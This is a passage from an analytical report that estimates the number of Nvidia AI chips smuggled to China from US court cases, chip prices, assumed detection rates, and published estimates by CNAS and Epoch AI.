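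Alleged deliveries add up to within 10% of the press total, mostly by luck. The press total is about $110 million too high for Texas, and Texas is a small part of the sum. If Dennis had used the $2.5 billion figure for Super Micro, which is just as prominent in the announcement, the press total would have been nearly $3 billion.

Admitted deliveries are far lower, at $10.8 million. That figure covers only Hsu's October 2024 order, because the plea does not divide the rest of the $160 million into completed and attempted exports. EconoTimes mentions court judgments among the five cases it reviews but gives no quantities for them. If Sun's sentencing or Liaw's trial establishes the $510 million, counting those earlier shipments will raise the total nearly fiftyfold.

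### From dollars to chips

The price per chip depends heavily on whether the buyer ordered baseboards or complete servers.

| Goods | Price per unit | Price per GPU, at eight per unit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 baseboard, Texas | $180,000 | $22,500 |
| H200 baseboard, Texas | $188,000 | $23,500 |
| Server in the December 2023 Thai purchase order | About $266,000 | About $33,300 |
| Server in Lui's order of 27 | About $281,000 | About $35,200 |

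Besides the baseboard, a server needs ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards, power supplies, cooling and a case, and the manufacturer charges for assembling it. Comparing the H100 baseboard's price with those of the two servers suggests these extras make up about a third of a server's price. The comparison is rough because the sales happened at different times and the model in Lui's servers is unknown.

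The mix of models also matters for the $510 million. The indictment refers to B200, H100 and H200 GPUs, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), but the published figures do not show how many servers contained each model. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance of 36,000, so it counts as about 2.28 H100s.

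The table below shows the extremes. It assumes eight GPUs per server, $266,000 to $300,000 for a server with H100s or H200s, and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with B200s. The B200 prices are assumptions because none of the cases includes a price for a B200 server.

| If every server held | Price per server | Servers | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s or H200s | $266,000 | About 1,920 | 15,300 | 15,300 |
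| H100s or H200s | $300,000 | 1,700 | 13,600 | 13,600 |
| B200s | $400,000 | 1,275 | 10,200 | 23,300 |
| B200s | $500,000 | 1,020 | 8,160 | 18,600 |

So $510 million bought about 8,200 to 15,300 chips, or 13,600 to 23,300 H100-equivalents. If more of the chips were B200s, fewer chips reached China but their total computing power was higher. Dividing by the Texas baseboard price would give about 22,300 chips, well above the top of the range.

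An FBI official quoted in the announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", which fits these figures badly. If $510 million was spread over fewer than 1,000 servers, the average price was more than $510,000. Expensive B200 machines could cost that much, but the official was more likely being imprecise, since the same announcement describes thousands of dummy servers standing in for real ones.

At $266,000 to $300,000 per server, Lui's $300 million comes to 8,000 to 9,000 chips if they were H100s. ALX's minimum of $20 million would buy 530 to 870 H100s, depending on whether it paid for servers or baseboards. Including the 2,000 to 2,400 chips from Texas and the 400 from Florida, alleged deliveries in all six cases total about 19,000 to 28,000 chips, or 24,000 to 36,000 H100-equivalents.

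Super Micro and Lui account for about 85% of those chips, and both counts are converted from dollar values. The range reflects only uncertainty about prices and models. Prosecutors describe most of the dollar values as "at least" or "more than" some amount, so the true number could be higher even if every price is right. It could also be much lower if the allegations are wrong, though the admitted minimum would still be 480 chips.

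### Rules for adding

The same chip can appear in two case files because resellers buy from one another. Raymond, the Alabama supplier in the Florida case, allegedly sold GPUs to Ho "and others" for export to China, and those others may appear in another prosecution. The best check is to match serial numbers. Without them, a reader can compare models, quantities, dates and shipping companies.

Even when we don't know whether two cases overlap, we can set limits on their combined total. If the cases involve *a* and *b* chips, the number of different chips is at least the larger of *a* and *b*, and at most *a* + *b*. ALX and EarthMade were both near Los Angeles and both allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Singapore in the same years. If every ALX chip were also in Lui's total, the two cases together would come to $300 million instead of $320 million, which hardly changes the tally.

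The $880 million of alleged deliveries covers October 2022 to July 2025, so it is not a yearly rate. Most of it cannot be split by year either, because the Lui and ALX totals each cover more than one. The $510 million was all in 2025, but it covers only about three weeks. Scaling it up to a full year would give almost $9 billion, more than three times what the buyer bought in two years. The buyer may also have been hurrying, because the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to start in mid-May.

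The rest of the Super Micro sales were uneven too. Fortune (2026) reports that the Southeast Asian company accounted for $99.7 million of revenue in fiscal 2024, which ended in June 2024, so at least $2.4 billion of the $2.5 billion must have come in the following 18 months. Splitting the total equally between 2024 and 2025 would probably put too much in 2024.

Orders placed in a sting should not be counted in any column if the chips never existed. An undercover agent can offer a buyer any number of imaginary GPUs, so the size of the order is evidence of demand but not of supply. None of these six cases appears to involve such an order. An undercover agent took part in the New Jersey operation, but the hardware was real. The Thai orders went to a real manufacturer, so they count as ordered but not delivered.

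Foreign prosecutions should be counted separately. In August 2026, Keelung prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case over B300 servers, which would add 592 chips allegedly delivered, at eight per server. An overlap with the $510 million in the Super Micro case looks unlikely because that indictment does not list the B300. But many of the Super Micro servers passed through Taiwan, and US prosecutors could later bring a case over the same B300 servers. The 592 chips should stay outside the American total until serial numbers or shipping records are public.

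## From known cases to total smuggling

If the prosecutors are right in all six federal cases, about 19,000 to 28,000 chips reached China between October 2022 and July 2025, equivalent in computing power to 24,000 to 36,000 H100s. The true total, T, is at least the number of chips delivered in known cases, D.

To estimate T itself, a reader needs the detection rate p, the share of smuggled chips that ends up in a public case. D is p times T, so T = D / p. With D at 30,000 H100-equivalents, the middle of the range, the result depends on p as follows:

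| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 |
| 2% | 1,500,000 |

The estimate of D is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 because prices and chip models are uncertain. The choice among these three detection rates changes T by a factor of 25, so the estimate of T depends mostly on the value assumed for p.

The rate also has to be a share of chips rather than of smugglers, because schemes differ so much in size. The Super Micro case alone accounts for more than half of the H100-equivalents in the tally. Investigators could catch nine smugglers out of ten, and p would still be low if the tenth smuggled most of the chips.

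### Why the cases don't reveal the detection rate

Measuring p would require knowing how much smuggling the investigators missed, and the cases they did bring are far from a random sample.

Some cases begin by luck. The Wire China reports that agents went to the New Jersey warehouse after they "received information" about pallets of GPUs there. Without that tip, the 888 to 1,460 chips they stopped might well have left the country unnoticed.

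US prosecutors also find it easier to investigate schemes that use American companies, warehouses or residents. Many Nvidia servers are made in Taiwan, and a broker can send them to China through Malaysia without their ever entering the United States. Foreign authorities have found some of these schemes. In Taiwan, prosecutors described a manager at Nvidia as the "central figure" in the case over 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, as CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

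A clean inspection is weak evidence that nothing is missing. EconoTimes reports that, besides the dummy servers, the Super Micro indictment describes a December 2025 recording of Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. A December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, had already found smugglers copying serial numbers onto other machines, according to the analyst Gregory Allen's testimony to Congress.

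Charges also come long after the shipments. Prosecutors charged Greg Lui in September 2026 over servers allegedly sent in 2023 and 2024. The gap in the Florida and Super Micro cases was about ten months. Prosecutors allege no delivery after July 2025 in any of the six cases, but that doesn't show that smuggling stopped then.

The delay can distort any estimate of p. At the start of 2026, the alleged deliveries in public cases came to about 3,000 to 3,700 chips. The Super Micro and Lui charges raised that tally six- to eightfold by October, although all the added chips had allegedly reached China by mid-2025. An estimate of p based on the January tally and a correct figure for total smuggling would have been six to eight times too low.

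### More smuggling or more enforcement

A rise in the number of cases may mean that smuggling has grown or that the government is looking harder. Funding for enforcement has grown. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025. Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of the bureau, put the figure for fiscal 2026 at $122 million in *FY27 BIS Budget*, with 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas. The administration has requested $301 million, 669 positions and 65 overseas officials for fiscal 2027. The servers allegedly diverted in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme were worth more than four times the 2026 enforcement budget.

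These people enforce the controls on all dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), so only some of them work on chips. The Wire China reports that the bureau has also lost staff steadily since the start of 2025, and a larger budget may not have brought more experienced investigators.

Agents' workload also makes it hard to infer a trend in smuggling from the number of cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Kessler testified that officials have more than they can handle. With that workload, the number of agents limits the number of cases. If smuggling doubled, the case count might hardly change, and p would fall by about half.

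### Methods for other hidden quantities

Drug trafficking researchers sometimes estimate total trafficking by scaling up from seizures. This works if inspectors check shipments at random, or if researchers have a separate estimate of how much contraband was produced. BIS instead checks the chip shipments it finds suspicious, and no public record shows where every Nvidia chip went.

Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology, estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. If prosecutors know of 20 schemes, journalists know of 30, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 6 = 100. The lists have to be independent, and researchers must be able to recognise the same scheme on both.

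Neither condition holds for chips. Journalists read indictments and investigators read the news, so their cases overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Cases are also hard to match because sellers in press reports go by names such as "William" and "Mike". *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, could not establish how many of the chips seen by the Financial Times were also in the Super Micro indictment.

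### How the tally could be too high

If only a fraction *a* of the alleged deliveries is real, the lower bound falls to *a*D and the estimate becomes *a*D / p.

Most of D is unproved. Without the Super Micro deliveries, D would be about 11,000 to 13,000 chips. The best-supported part is the Texas case, where shipping records account for 480 chips. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s for Hao Global and describes this as the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal. If that is correct, 1,776 is a better minimum than 480, and the estimate of about 2,200 from dollar values is somewhat high.

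The tally already leaves out attempted exports, which would add nearly 5,000 chips to the Texas figure alone.

Whether an acquittal should lower D depends on the reason for it. The chips should come out of D if jurors doubted that they reached China, but stay in if jurors accepted that they arrived and doubted that the defendant knew the destination. The failure of a charge because a judge excluded evidence is not by itself a reason to remove chips from D.

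### Estimates of total smuggling

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers in one route, while in the other, cloud companies set up as fronts buy large volumes and send some of the chips on to China. The inputs came largely from press reports, and CNAS published the estimate before any of the six US cases became public.

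The known cases can't be divided exactly by year. Lui's company received $176 million from Malaysian shippers in the first ten months of 2024, enough for roughly 5,000 chips, and Hao Global's first order was for another 480. If all of the Lui, ALX, Texas and Florida deliveries fell in 2024, the total would be nearly 13,000. The known cases are therefore about 4% to 9% of the CNAS median. CNAS's lowest figure, 10,000, is hard to believe unless the allegations are wrong or US authorities caught at least half of all smuggling.

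Epoch AI's estimate is newer and covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two calculations:

- Diversion: Epoch AI lists chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing, discounts them for error, and divides by an assumed detection rate. The median result is about 530,000.
- Resale: it multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median result is about 700,000.

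The assumed detection rate has a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%), and acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show where in the range the true rate lies.

The alleged deliveries in the six cases come to about 4% to 5% of Epoch AI's median. This doesn't conflict with its 25% detection rate, because Epoch AI starts from a much larger D of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two entries make up nearly 90% of D, including the Super Micro case at 141,000. Epoch AI lists the full $2.5 billion of sales for that case, though its model allows that as little as half reached China. Epoch AI cites the prosecutors' statement that "most" of the servers the defendants had the buyer order went to China. If "most" means at least $1.25 billion, the alleged deliveries in the six cases rise to about 7% to 11%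 of the median.

The other large entry, at 111,000, is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that does not appear in the six cases. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The model treats anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 as smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

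So applying Epoch AI's 25% to the tally of court cases would be a mistake. It would give 120,000 H100-equivalents, well below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on the cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have more reason to hide the goods when they leave Malaysia than when they arrive in China, where selling the chips is legal. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale, but it could also include servers without restricted chips or reflect differences in how the two countries record goods in transit.

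Journalists have looked at the market from the buyers' end. Allen writes that The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each provided evidence of more than $100 million in completed H100 deals. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* uses sellers' advertisements, photographs and interviews to describe the trade between April and July 2025. Sellers may exaggerate, and several brokers may offer the same chips.

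| Estimate | Period | Amount | Uses the US cases? | Share in known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | No | 4% to 9% |
| Epoch AI, model | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Yes | 4% to 5% |
| Epoch AI, customs gap | 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion through Malaysia | No | At most 28% |
| The Information | To mid-2024 | More than $800 million | No | At most 40% |
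| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion | No | About 50% |

The shares in the last three rows are higher mainly because those amounts cover only one route or one group of sellers. The Financial Times comparison also compares a manufacturer's price with resale prices. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge, so the $510 million of Super Micro servers could have sold for $765 million to $1 billion. Three weeks of one scheme would then account for most of a three-month market. The market was probably larger than the newspaper could document, or many of the servers went straight to their users.

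The agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took its method for the resale calculation from CNAS, and about half of the chips on Epoch AI's diversion list come from US court cases. Dividing the tally by Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 doesn't measure p either, because that estimate already depends on an assumed detection rate.

### What Nvidia and two analysts conclude

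Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

Nvidia had earlier told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are complex systems and it doesn't support or repair restricted products. This argument fits the Texas case best, since Hsu bought bare baseboards that someone still had to build into servers. But the Super Micro and Lui cases, which account for about 85% of the chips in the tally, involve complete servers. The alleged Super Micro deliveries alone would be enough for a cluster of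 8,000 to 15,000 GPUs. Buyers who pay up to twice the normal price presumably expect the machines to work, although the case files don't show how well the machines run without Nvidia's help.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, was struck that the Texas scheme ran through the United States, where enforcement is most active, and asked how many more like it there were. Heim thought such schemes were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs needed for the most advanced models, but were large enough to supply research institutes or military users. It would take about 45 deliveries like Hao Global's to reach 100,000 chips, which supports Heim's view for schemes of that size. The Super Micro case weakens it as a general rule, because that scheme alone delivered roughly 40,000 to 75,000 chips if the whole $2.5 billion went to China. Even so, a large total does not mean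 that any single buyer has a large cluster.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who helped produce the CNAS estimate, sees "quite a lot of people who are opportunistically smuggling", such as trading companies that discover how profitable GPUs are. Two large cases dominate the tally, but small schemes are probably under-represented because overworked agents have good reason to pass over small sellers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. If each sold 24 a month, the total would be about 20,000 a year, as many chips as the low end of the whole tally. Some of those chips may have come from the large schemes, so there could be many small sellers even if a few large schemes supply most of the chips.

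### Computing power and users outside the cases

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data to build AI models in data centres there, and Malaysia's government said it was verifying the account (Fortune (2025)). Renting computing power abroad has generally been legal, subject to sanctions and limits on how customers use it. However, the November 2026 rule now requires licences for chips going to large facilities that serve Chinese companies. CBS News also found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

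None of this counts towards T, but it means a fall in T wouldn't necessarily leave Chinese companies with less computing power. They might be smuggling fewer chips because they are renting more in Malaysia.

The cases also reveal little about who uses the smuggled chips. The chips can usually be traced only as far as a broker or freight company. The Wire China traced Fortune Global, the buyer in Hao Global's January 2025 order, to a Shenzhen logistics company, which may have been buying for someone else. Other records identify a few users. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents it found and considers its figures almost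 certainly too low.
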